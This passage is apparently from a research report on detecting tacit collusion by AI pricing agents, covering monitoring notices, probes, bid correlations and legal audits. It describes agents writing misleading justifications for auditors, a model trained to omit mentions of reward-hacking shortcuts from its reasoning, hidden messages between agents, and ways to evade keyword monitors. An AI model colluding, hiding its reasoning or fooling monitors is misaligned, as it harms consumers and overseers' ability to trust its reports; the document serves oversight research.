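The written record failed to reveal strategy in two ways. In what Anto and Vazquez call cosmetic compliance, the public justification left out strategic thinking that appeared in the private notes, much as a firm might give a false explanation for its conduct. An investigator with access to the notes can catch this. In other cases, the notes did not reveal the strategy either, so comparing them with the public justification would not have helped.

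Sonnet's notes show how a sincere-looking record can mislead. Someone who read them without knowing about the veto might conclude that the agent had found the competitive price by itself and would keep charging it. But if the veto was holding the price down, the price could rise again as soon as the overseer left.

Across the three models, the flag gave the cleanest information, perhaps because a fixed question leaves an agent less room to choose its words than a paragraph of justification does. But none of the three kinds of text reliably showed how the agent had understood the rule. Anto and Vazquez attribute this to agents writing all three for their own purposes, not for an auditor. A firm could cheaply add a disclosure flag to its pricing software, and the flag would be useful to an investigator, though an unset flag does not show that an agent is competing.

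### Telling agents that someone is watching

If an agent that writes differently for different readers learns that someone is monitoring it, it might change its behaviour or only its writing. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested this with the small version of DeepSeek-R1, in 20 markets for each notice about monitoring.

| Notice to the agents | Average price | Δ |
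|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Somebody will monitor their behaviour | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Somebody will monitor their thoughts | 1.72 | 0.44 |
| Somebody will monitor both | 1.57 | 0.28 |

The agents seem to have priced more competitively only when someone was watching their prices, though chance could easily explain the drop in Δ from 0.44 to 0.28. The fall in the average price to 1.57 with both notices is stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only one or two times in a hundred. Even with both notices, the price was well above the competitive level.

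A judge model read the reasoning traces and estimated how likely collusion was. The notices changed its estimates only slightly. In one combination, agents that had received the hint about raising prices together colluded significantly more if the notice also led them to expect someone to monitor their thoughts, while the judge's estimate stayed about the same. The researchers tried many combinations, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

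Garra tested a notice that mentioned consequences: "Sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties." Agents given the profit wording charged 1.73 on average without the notice and 1.58 with it. The price-based Δ fell from 0.57 to 0.24, though six of the seven markets still ended above the competitive price. With the undercutting wording, which had produced prices below the competitive level, the average price rose slightly, from 1.40 to 1.45.

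Garra also counted the sentences in the agents' plans that mentioned a price war, and found 1,610 without any intervention and 503 with the notice. The first count appears to cover 42 markets and the second only 14. If so, the average fell only from about 38 sentences per market to 36, much less than the substantial reduction that Garra reports. The table also shows per-market figures for agents with the profit wording, and includes the two other measures that Garra tested.

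| Measure | Average price | Sentences about price wars per market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 41 |
| Notice | 1.58 | 30 |
| Deducting expected legal damages from profits | 1.51 | 59 |
| Adding a third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 11 |

(The average prices come from seven markets each, and the first count of sentences from 21. The third seller also lowered the competitive price, to about 1.39.)

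Deducting damages brought the price close to the competitive level, yet the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. A regulator who judged the measures by what the agents wrote would have rejected this one as harmful. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few markets, but the number of suspicious sentences was clearly a poor guide to prices.

The notice also added some groups of sentences about complying with antitrust law to the plans. Agents with the profit wording still wrote about maintaining a stable, profitable price and about the competitor's commitment to it. A search for statements of good intentions would have found many in markets where prices were still too high.

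### Training a model to avoid certain words

Training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning, and it affects everyone who uses the model, whereas a notice affects one agent at a time. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any product, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

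During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, the words stayed roughly as frequent as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

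The model seems to have changed its wording more than its willingness to mention shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%, compared with a 61% fall in the keywords. A keyword search would therefore have overstated the drop in mentions. A careful reader could still have found nearly two thirds of the shortcuts in the reasoning.

However, a trace that didn't mention a shortcut became much weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one. Suppose a model that takes no shortcut never writes about one, and the probability of a shortcut is 0.25 before anyone reads the trace. A trace with no mention of a shortcut would have lowered that probability to 0.04 at the start of training, but only to 0.11 by the end.

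A developer that wanted to stop its model from colluding might give a lower score to reasoning that mentions price wars or a competitor's cooperation. A pricing agent could then improve its score by charging less or by writing about something else. Charging less would reduce its profit, which the developer is probably also scoring, so the agent is more likely to learn to write about something else. The developer would end up with a model that charges 1.70 and has an unremarkable reasoning trace. Garra's deduction for damages avoided this problem because it depended on prices, so the agents could reduce it only by charging less.

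Leaving the reasoning trace out of the scoring only partly solves the problem. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways written reasoning can become less informative. One, which it credits to Drori and colleagues, is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the final answer, so what it learns from scores on its answers can carry over to its reasoning. Training a pricing agent to give managers reassuring explanations might therefore make its private reasoning more reassuring too. The paper also shows that a badly chosen training goal can itself make reasoning harder to monitor.

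Models differ in how much they can control their written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist. An investigator may likewise have to interpret a trace written before anyone had tested the model's control over its reasoning.

### Hidden messages

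Agents can also hide messages in ordinary text, a technique called steganography. A sentence may then have a plain meaning for most readers and another for the intended recipient. The sender and receiver need a shared way of reading the text, which is an obstacle for agents of two firms that have had no contact. The obstacle may be smaller if both agents run on the same model.

The market experiments offer no clear example of coordination disappearing from the written record. Agents in the standard pricing game had no messages in which to hide coordination, and those that could talk mostly proposed prices openly. The closest case is the sellers that kept signalling with single symbols after the researchers limited their messages to five characters. The symbols were cryptic, but anyone who read the earlier conversation could see that the sellers were still trying to coordinate.

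Proof that one firm's agent had sent another firm's agent a hidden price proposal would be extremely strong evidence of collusion between the agents, because honest sellers have almost no reason to send one. But the possibility of a hidden message proves nothing, since nobody can show that a text doesn't contain one. The suspicion deserves attention only if the text affects the agent that receives it, for example if that agent raises its price after reading a routine product description but not when the investigator removes the description.

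### What it costs to avoid leaving evidence

Kovacic and colleagues considered what cartels would do once they learned which evidence courts found most convincing. They expected tougher enforcement to push firms towards subtler methods than secret meetings. But they argued that the strongest plus factors are hard to avoid, because a cartel needs the conduct that produces them.

For example, a cartel that divides the market by shares can use payments between members at the end of the year to compensate a member that sold too little. Without payments, every member has to hit its agreed share exactly, which requires much closer monitoring. If courts also treated unusually stable shares as suspicious, the members would have to make their shares fluctuate on purpose and would have no way to settle the differences. Members could also leave their old sales bonuses in place to avoid suspicion, but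 their sales staff would then keep chasing market share and undermine the higher price. Having to avoid such evidence might even deter firms from colluding at all.

The argument depends on Kovacic and colleagues' presumption that if an action almost never occurs without collusion, the cartel must find it important. This is sensible for cartels but doubtful for text. A phrase can be rare in innocent files and common in collusive ones without being useful to the agents that write it, in which case they could remove it without losing anything.

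Some sentences do affect prices. The sentences about price wars that Fish and colleagues implanted raised the next price by 0.039 on average. If losing such a sentence lowered both firms' prices from 1.70 by the same amount, each would lose about 1.1 per round, or roughly 4% of its profit. But an agent could avoid even this small loss by expressing the same plan in other words, and an investigator who searches for a particular phrase gives the firm a reason to change only the wording.

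| What the firms give up | What it would cost them |
|---|---|
| The words "price war" | Nothing, if other words do the same job |
| All plans and notes | Little for some models: agents without notes still reached a Δ of 0.44 |
| Messages between the agents | Nothing if they can coordinate through prices, more if they have to negotiate |
| Retaliation against price cuts | Up to 8.1 of the 30.4 that each firm earns per round at 1.70, if the price falls to the competitive level |

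The argument therefore holds for retaliation, partly for messages, and hardly at all for the wording of an agent's notes. Inventing evidence is also easier in text. A cartel that artificially varies its members' market shares risks a quarrel among them, but an agent can add a paragraph about customer demand to its notes without affecting anything else.

If someone at the firm tells the agent not to mention competitors, or changes the software so that it stops keeping notes, a record of that decision may survive as evidence. Courts have drawn inferences from executives' use of pay phones to call competitors, and they might draw similar inferences from such a decision. But a cautious legal department with nothing to hide could give a similar instruction, so the reason and the timing matter.

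It also matters who removed the words. In the earlier invented case, 30% of colluding agents and 10% of others write about price wars, so the phrase has a strength of 3 as evidence of collusion. If the developer trains the model to use the phrase 80% less often in all circumstances, the figures fall to 6% and 2%. The strength is still 3, but the investigator will seldom find the phrase. If only colluding firms filter it out, at the same rate, the figures become 6% and 10%. The strength then falls to 0.6, so finding the phrase would count slightly in a firm's favour.

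Dated records of the model version and software settings would help tell these cases apart. When a developer retrains a model, the phrase should become rarer in all its customers' files at about the same time. If it vanished from only two competitors' files in the week after they learned of the investigation, retraining would be an unlikely explanation.

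## Detecting coordination without relying on words

If the files contain nothing about coordination, an investigator can still study how the agents' decisions relate to one another. With access to the model itself, the investigator can also study its internal activity while it writes.

### Acting in step without a message

When two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. Economists call such obvious choices focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models puzzles of this kind. The models often matched one another as well as people do or better, and models from the same family matched more often. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option on the list. Two pricing agents with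 that habit could settle on the same price, and their reasoning traces would not reveal why.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model play each other for a single round, with no messages and no history. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, which resembles a round of pricing because each player gains by undercutting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither undercuts than if both do. On a scale where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 the best joint outcome, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in this game and two others, so it captured about half of the gain from cooperating even though nobody could punish it for undercutting.

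Copies of a model did much worse when they had to choose different actions, and several small models came close to the worst possible result. Small models also mostly failed in groups of four or more. A shared model may therefore help two firms hold the same price more than it helps them take turns winning contracts. However, the researchers told every copy that it was facing copies of itself, and a pricing agent usually doesn't have this information about its rival.

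### Bids that look competitive one at a time

Coordination of this kind can be profitable even if each firm's own prices look normal. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, show this for auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. (A bidder's "marginal" is how often it makes each bid, ignoring what the others do.)

Suppose two agents bid repeatedly for items worth 100 to each of them. Each bids 60 half the time and 80 the other half.

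| Bids | Price the seller receives | How often, if independent | How often, if in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 60 | 60 | 25% | 50% |
| A bids 60, B bids 80 | 80 | 25% | Never |
| A bids 80, B bids 60 | 80 | 25% | Never |
| Both 80 | 80 | 25% | 50% |

The seller receives 75 on average when the bidders act independently and 70 when they always bid the same amount. The bidders' combined profit rises from 25 to 30. In both cases, each bidder bids 60 half of the time and 80 the other half, so neither bidder's bids alone reveal the difference. Taking turns to bid high would be worse for the bidders, although it sounds more like a conspiracy, because the seller would then always receive 80.

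Sellers can gain in the same way. If two shops each charge 1.50 or 1.90 with equal probability, a customer who buys at the lower price pays 1.60 on average when the shops choose their prices independently and 1.70 when they always charge the same price.

So no test of a single bidder's record can detect the coordination. A test that wrongly flags 5% of independent bidders will also flag 5% of coordinating bidders, however many bids it examines, because the two kinds of record are statistically identical. Xu and colleagues prove this for any link between bidders that does not carry over from one round to the next. If the link did carry over, so that both bidders stayed low for several rounds at a time, each bidder's own record would contain streaks that a test could detect.

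### Comparing pairs of bidders

The coordination does show up when an auditor compares two bidders' records. The auditor first splits each bid into two parts,

$$b_{it} = g_{it} + e_{it}$$

where $g_{it}$ is what public information predicts bidder i will bid in round t, and $e_{it}$ is the remainder. The test is whether the remainders of two bidders are correlated. In the example the prediction is always 70 and the remainders are −10 or +10, so the correlation is 0 for independent bidders and 1 for bidders in step. In between, at a correlation of ρ, the seller receives 75 − 5ρ on average.

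Xu and colleagues looked for such correlations among real language models. They made 60 agents by giving each of 20 models, from 19 developers, three different instructions in turn. The agents bid for 200 rounds at each of five temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. The table gives the results for the strictest auditor, which saw everything the agents saw about each item.

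| Temperature | Correlation, same model | 95% interval | Correlation, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | 0.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

Bids from agents that shared a model were slightly correlated, though the effect was clearly above zero at only one temperature and vanished at 1.0, a common default. At a temperature of 0.3, the effect ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 across developers. In the two-bid example, a correlation of 0.053 would cost the seller about 0.27 per item, or 0.4% of the price. An auditor with records from only two firms would need about 2,800 rounds for a good chance of detecting that correlation. The experiment is good evidence that a shared model can link competitors' bids, but not that the link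 does much harm.

Many of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer ones may behave differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models make more similar mistakes, as do models from the same company. Firms that use models from different developers are not always independent either. Xu and colleagues cite *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the forecasting errors of three separately developed models. Xu and colleagues suggest that forecasts converge because all competent models approach the same truth, whereas a bid has no correct answer.

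The correlation an auditor finds also depends on what the auditor knows. An auditor that saw only two of the six facts about each item would have measured a correlation of 0.110 instead of 0.053 at a temperature of 0.3. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models agree "too much" only relative to some assumption about how independent models would behave. Similarly, two sellers' prices might move together because of a wholesale cost that the investigator never recorded.

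This problem is severe in a real market. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in the auctions that decide who assembles the next block of transactions on Ethereum, a blockchain. These bidders do not use language models. Many of their bids are strongly correlated for lawful reasons, such as when one company operates several bidders. To flag no more than 5% of the pairs that seemed innocent, a test would have to ignore every correlation below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on which pairs the auditor excludes in advance. More data would not help. With 3,000 rounds instead of 100, the correlation that chance could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the correlations between real bidders hardly changed. Five conspirators who kept their correlations just below the 0.50 threshold could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue.

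Xu and colleagues therefore propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to tell conspirators from lawful partners. They use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, and define a bidder's share as how often it held the highest bid. Counting 40 bidders separately gave an index of 0.066, equivalent to about 15 equal firms. Grouping the bidders by known operator gave 0.228, equivalent to about four. Grouping bidders by correlation can find operators that no label identifies, but in one case it merged two separate companies. The figures cover only one day.

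None of this helps with the two agents pricing at 1.70. Their prices never change, so there is no remainder to correlate, and the investigator would still have to force a price cut.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple statistical classifier that learns to tell something about a model, such as whether it is lying, from its activations (its internal lists of numbers). In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise collusion among groups of agents.

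Their training runs simulated committees of four agents choosing between two options, for example which of two patients should receive a liver. In half of the runs, two of the agents had secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel in which to plan. The probe learned which direction in the activations best separated these agents from honest ones, and gave every agent a score $s$ for how far its activations lay in that direction. The researchers then combined the four scores in several ways. One was to compare the two highest with the two lowest:

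$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{[3]} + s_{[4]})$$

The researchers tested the probes, without retraining them, on blackjack and six other kinds of task, including code review and stock recommendations. In blackjack, one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through casual remarks, such as comments about the weather, using a code that each pair invented for itself.

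The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen collusive run above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

| Model | Committees | Six other tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 (three tasks only) | 0.99 |

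GPT-OSS-20B has a score for only three of the six other tasks, because in the rest its agents refused to collude or failed the researchers' checks that they had colluded. The figures are for the best of five ways of combining the activations or scores, and which way was best varied. For GPT-OSS-20B on blackjack, the other four scored between 0.40 and 0.77. An investigator would have to choose a method without knowing which would work. A method with a high AUROC can also miss most collusive runs when false alarms are kept rare. On the six other tasks with Llama, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%.

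In the blackjack test, the conversations contained enough evidence to identify the card-counting teams if the reader knew what to look for. After seeing examples of card counting, Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 20 teams with no false alarms. The probes seemed far better than readers that hadn't seen those examples. A Qwen3-32B judge caught one team, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11, again with no false alarms, after seeing examples from the committees. That second result is a fair comparison because the probes had also learned from the committees.

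Most pricing agents have no instructions to collude, so the results on spontaneous collusion matter more. Rose and colleagues used a task in which two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough text to do so properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and three of them did no better than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the agents were colluding or careless. Claude Sonnet 5 found explanations that mentioned coordination in only two of the 229 rounds.

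### Why the detectors scored so well

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found three flaws in how researchers had tested such detectors. Its experiments included 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, mostly with Qwen3-14B. Some agents received the instruction to collude and a note saying they had decided to refuse, and they did refuse.

Rose and colleagues scored each committee after it had voted. By then, a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990. The same rule detects no collusion before the vote. This undermines the perfect committee scores but not the blackjack scores, since those games have no vote.

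**The probes mostly detect the instruction.** In the earlier tests, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe in the same way as Rose and colleagues, it could not distinguish colluders from agents that had received the instruction but refused (an AUROC of 0.46). A rebuilt version of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, so it was only 1.04 times as likely to flag a colluder as a refuser.

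Including refusers in the training seemed to solve the problem, with an AUROC of 1.00, but the score fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed. Part of the fall may be due to the unfamiliar input, and the scores for two other models stayed higher (0.77 and 0.80). Even so, the colluders' secret role was always in their instructions, so all the scores in the table, including those for blackjack, are weaker evidence that collusion can be detected without relying on words.

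**A text monitor cannot detect collusion that never appears in the text.** In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. At a 1% false-alarm rate, even a reader given the option that every member supported in each round caught only 5% of attempts. A probe that beats such a reader may do so only because it has access to the instruction, which the reader cannot see, and not because it is better at recognising collusion.

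Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions that let them choose whether to collude, then trained a probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. The probe could not rely on differences in the instructions, but it still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. The best version caught 45% of attempts to collude in committees at a 1% false alarm rate. An alarm was therefore 45 times as likely when agents were colluding as when they were not, which would raise a starting probability of collusion from 0.25 to 0.94. That ratio is unlikely to hold in other settings. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their strongest probe between committees and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% to 4%.

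The researchers also trained the aim of colluding into a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), so no instruction mentioned it. Their strongest probe separated these agents from others almost perfectly (0.995), but at its usual threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the innocent groups. The probe did no better than guessing on an earlier set of conversations in which agents had begun to collude on their own. A simple word count scored 0.89 there, because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

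A probe that detects secret instructions is useful if someone has tampered with an agent and the investigator cannot see how. It adds little if the investigator already has both firms' instructions and knows that the firms told their agents only to maximise profit. No one has yet tested these probes on agents in the standard pricing game.

### Who could run these tests

Comparing bids requires records from at least two competitors. Firms that pooled their private bids to check for coordination would be engaging in the kind of information exchange that courts treat as a plus factor, so the test is better suited to an authority, an auctioneer or an online marketplace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical marketplace that monitors all its sellers' prices and automatically suspends agents whose price rises match. Automatic suspension would be too hasty,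 since a rise in everyone's costs produces the same pattern.

Using a probe requires access to the model's weights, and finding a colluding group requires every agent's activations. A firm that runs an open model has this access. If the firm rents a closed model, only the provider has it, and when two competitors use different providers, each provider can examine only one competitor's agents. An investigator who obtains the weights later can recreate the activations by running the saved text back through the model. This requires a complete record of the agent's words, even though the probe does not rely on their meaning.

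### Dependence that nobody chose

Two firms that rent the same model could submit bids that rise and fall together without ever communicating. Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Rose and colleagues cite one by Foxabbott and others under which agents collude if they act to benefit jointly at someone else's expense, whatever they intend. These bidders might meet that definition. Rose and colleagues' own definition also requires communication, which can include watching what other agents did earlier, so bidders linked only by a shared model would not meet it.

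They would fail Harrington's test too, because no round depends on the one before and no threat sustains the pattern. When both agents bid 60, either could bid 61 and win for certain, so the pattern lasts only while neither notices this. Xu and colleagues show that if each bidder kept adjusting its strategy to exploit the shared pattern, the bidders would eventually return to competitive bidding.

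There is also no agreement for a court to find. The correlation is weak evidence of one, because innocent firms that share a model would produce it too. It matters more if somebody brought it about deliberately. For example, two competitors might arrange to use the same model at a low temperature, or a vendor might advertise the effect to both.

If nobody chose to coordinate, the harm is more like that of a merger, which can reduce the number of independent competitors without anyone conspiring. Counting independent decision-makers suits such cases. According to Keppo and colleagues, Gal and Rubinfeld have argued that merger reviews should consider how similar the firms' algorithms are. Keppo and colleagues reply that the goals firms give their agents may matter at least as much as the models. A regulator could also require a higher temperature, which weakened the correlation in Xu and colleagues'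 experiment, but this also made the bids more erratic, so the requirement would make firms' bidding less precise.

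## Carrying out an audit and using the text in a legal case

Counting independent decision-makers would not help much if the two agents at 1.70 ran on unrelated models. Harrington's more direct proposal is to ban certain pricing algorithms. American courts look for communication between firms because nobody can observe a manager's strategy. When a program sets the price, its strategy is "in principle, observable". An authority could prohibit pricing rules that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, without proving an agreement. It would identify such rules by reading the program's code, or by testing the program under different market conditions and recording the prices it chose.

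Harrington gives the example of a market with two firms and two possible prices, where the ban would cover any pricing rule that depends on the rival's past prices. Harrington acknowledges that this would go too far in a real market, because firms need competitors' prices to estimate their own demand. To find a better definition, researchers would simulate many markets and look for properties that pricing rules have when prices end up high but not when prices end up competitive. They would then forbid those properties and rerun the simulations to check that high prices became rarer and competitive prices stayed the same.

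An investigator can't learn how a language model sets prices by reading its code, so an audit has to rely on testing. Harrington saw two difficulties with testing. There are too many market conditions to try them all, and a program that keeps learning may have changed since it set last year's prices. An agent's text helps with both. If its notes include an instruction to match any price cut, the investigator can start by testing how it responds to a price cut. An agent of this kind usually learns by rewriting its notes while the model stays fixed, so an investigator with dated notes and the same model can restore the agent roughly as it was in a particular week.

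An agent's notes can differ from the strategy it follows. When Tran and Yu told GPT-5.2 that only the current round counted, it stopped fully matching price cuts, although its plans still included the rule to do so. The text is best used to decide what to test and to interpret the result.

### Securing the records

An audit has to begin by stopping the firms and their suppliers from losing the evidence.

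| Record | Who usually holds it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and their earlier versions | The firm or its vendor | The software keeps only the current version |
| Plans and notes | The firm | Each round overwrites the last |
| Market data the agent saw | The firm | The log has the prices but not the exact text sent to the model |
| Model version and settings | The firm and the model's provider | The provider updates or withdraws the model |
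| Reasoning trace | The firm for an open model, the provider for most closed ones | The firm has only a summary, or nothing |
| Messages | Both firms and any email or chat service | One side deletes its copy |

Daniel Glad of the Justice Department is more optimistic. In "Old Crime, New Code", a speech that Mayer Brown's *Collusion by Code* (2026) dates to 14 May 2026, he said that collusion leaves a larger paper trail when it moves into software, because every query to a pricing assistant creates a log and every change of settings has a timestamp. However, the software keeps these records only if someone has set it up to do so.

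The reasoning trace is the hardest record to get. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that customers see a summary of the reasoning, "never the raw chain of thought", and that a setting can leave out the summary too. By contrast, the May 2026 survey described earlier reported that customers could get the full text. Access also depends on the model version. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary with an encrypted copy of the rest.

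The encrypted copy of the reasoning could be valuable. Patrick McCanna, a blogger, searched the logs on his own computer for Claude's reasoning and found a 600-character string and no readable text. He writes in *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that Anthropic holds the key and that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning. An investigator should make sure the firm preserves these strings, even though they look like gibberish, and should ask the provider early whether it can decrypt them.

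A gap in the log doesn't show that the firm deleted something, because the model may not have returned a reasoning summary. A reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes missing summaries as a known problem with the older o3 model, particularly when a request gave it tools.

Providers' rules can also interfere with reruns. Anthropic says that for certain accounts and models, its system returns an error if a user has changed the text before an earlier block of reasoning, unless the user removes that block. Under this rule, an investigator who deletes one sentence about price wars from a long conversation would also have to remove any reasoning that follows it, and should remove the same reasoning from the unedited version before comparing the prices. An agent that starts a fresh request each round, as in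 the design by Fish and colleagues, avoids the problem.

Finally, the investigator has to know which model the firm used. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that a developer can change a model by 1% and release it under a new name, and that there is no accepted standard for when a changed model counts as a different one. If the original model is no longer available, the investigator should at least check that its replacement reproduces the old prices from the old files before anyone relies on it.

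### Searching the files and testing the agents

Before reading the files, the investigator should write down which phrases or questions to use, which rounds to search and what will count as a hit. Otherwise it is easy to mistake a chance match for evidence. Suppose an investigator tries 40 phrases that have nothing to do with collusion, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant. If the phrases are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will look significant. Reading may suggest better phrases, so it is sensible to set aside half of the files and test new ideas only on those.

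To find out how often the same passage appears without collusion, the investigator reruns each agent with its real instructions against a program that always charges 1.70, and applies the same search to the new notes. The investigator then forces first one agent and then the other to cut its price in a copy of the market. Some of these cuts last several rounds.

Ideally, one group would search the text and another would run the tests, and neither would know the other's results until both had finished. Someone who has just read a plan to retaliate may interpret a small price change as retaliation.

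### Combining text and behaviour

Suppose researchers used a long series of forced price cuts to sort 2,000 runs of similar agents into two groups: 1,000 in which the agents were tacitly colluding and 1,000 in which prices were equally high for innocent reasons. They then applied the investigator's much shorter audit to every run, checking whether an agent matched a single price cut and whether its notes contained a rule for doing so. The counts are invented, and the last column assumes odds of 3 to 1 against collusion before the audit.

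| Result of the audit | Collusive runs | Innocent runs | Strength | Probability of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the cut, has the rule | 480 | 24 | 20 | 0.87 |
| Matches the cut, no rule | 320 | 56 | 5.7 | 0.66 |
| Doesn't match the cut, has the rule | 60 | 66 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 140 | 854 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

In total, 800 collusive runs and 80 innocent ones matched the cut, so the behavioural test has a strength of 10. It raises the probability of collusion from 0.25 to

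$$\frac{1}{1 + 3/10} \approx 0.77$$

The rule appeared in 540 collusive runs and 90 innocent ones, which gives the text a strength of 6 on its own. But the investigator already knows that this agent matched the cut. Among runs that did so, the rule appeared in 480 of 800 collusive ones (60%) and 24 of 80 innocent ones (30%), so the text has a strength of only 2 once the test result is known. The correct calculation is

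$$\frac{1}{1 + 3/(10 \times 2)} \approx 0.87$$

Multiplying 10 by 6 would overstate the evidence and give a probability of 0.95. Innocent agents that match price cuts often have a rule for doing so, so the text partly repeats what the test has shown and is weaker evidence as a result. The mistake could decide a case, because 0.95 is above Kovacic and colleagues' rough threshold of 0.90 for a criminal conviction and the correct figure is below it.

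The table also shows why an investigator should run the test even after finding a damning note. If the agent doesn't match the cut, the rule gives a probability of collusion of 0.23, slightly lower than before the audit.

The figure of 0.87 is the probability of tacit collusion. The probability that people at the two firms made an agreement has to be calculated separately.

### Choosing a threshold

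Whether 0.87 is enough depends on what the authority wants to do and on the cost of each kind of error. If W is the harm from wrongly condemning an innocent firm, M is the harm from missing a colluding one, and p is the probability of collusion, then acting is better when $pM > (1-p)W$, or

$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

If a wrongful condemnation is nine times as harmful as missing real collusion, the threshold for condemning is a 0.9 probability of collusion. If the two errors are equally harmful, it is 0.5. A probability of 0.87 could therefore justify demanding more documents or changing how the agents work, but not sending someone to prison.

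Harrington uses the same ratio of probabilities to judge a ban on pricing algorithms, and warns that the legal rule with the highest ratio isn't necessarily the best. The invented figures illustrate this for 4,000 markets, of which 1,000 are collusive. A legal rule that condemns every agent that matches the price cut catches 800 collusive markets and condemns 240 innocent ones. Also requiring a written rule in the agent's notes doubles the ratio and reduces the wrongful condemnations to 72, but catches only 480 collusive markets. Firms would also learn to keep such rules out of the notes.

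### Whose words are they?

A court would have to decide what an agent's words prove about the firm. It is fairly straightforward to use them as evidence of how the agent sets prices, much like the records of any other machine, but much harder to use them to show that the firm agreed to something.

A company can be criminally liable for an employee's antitrust violation even if the employee broke company policy, as a federal appeals court held in *Basic Construction* (1983). Harrington doubts that the same would apply to software under current law. An agreement requires mutual understanding, and Harrington cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that a person could answer questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding a word. An agent's notes may seem to strengthen the case for understanding, since the agent may write that a rival keeps its price high because it expects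 the agent to do the same, but by Searle's argument the right words do not prove understanding.

The Justice Department looks for intent in people. In Glad's view, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system" and depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, so it matters whether a manager read the agent's plans. Glad also cites a paper by Asil and Wollmann, which concluded that criminal liability was probable if an AI tool communicated with a competitor's pricing manager.

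Witnesses can explain what the files don't show, such as who read the notes and why somebody changed a setting. Glad expects engineers, data scientists and product managers to come forward, partly because the department now pays for information. It paid its first reward, $1 million, in January 2026.

**Admissibility.** The American hearsay rule restricts the use of statements made outside court to prove that what they assert is true. It applies to statements by people, so an agent's notes may fall outside it. A manager's instructions are statements by a person, but an opponent can usually use them against the firm. The investigator would still have to show that the notes are genuine and that the agent read them. An expert witness would probably present the reruns in federal court, and the judge would have to find the expert's method reliable. Known error rates help show reliability, which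 is another reason to count how often the audit flags innocent runs.

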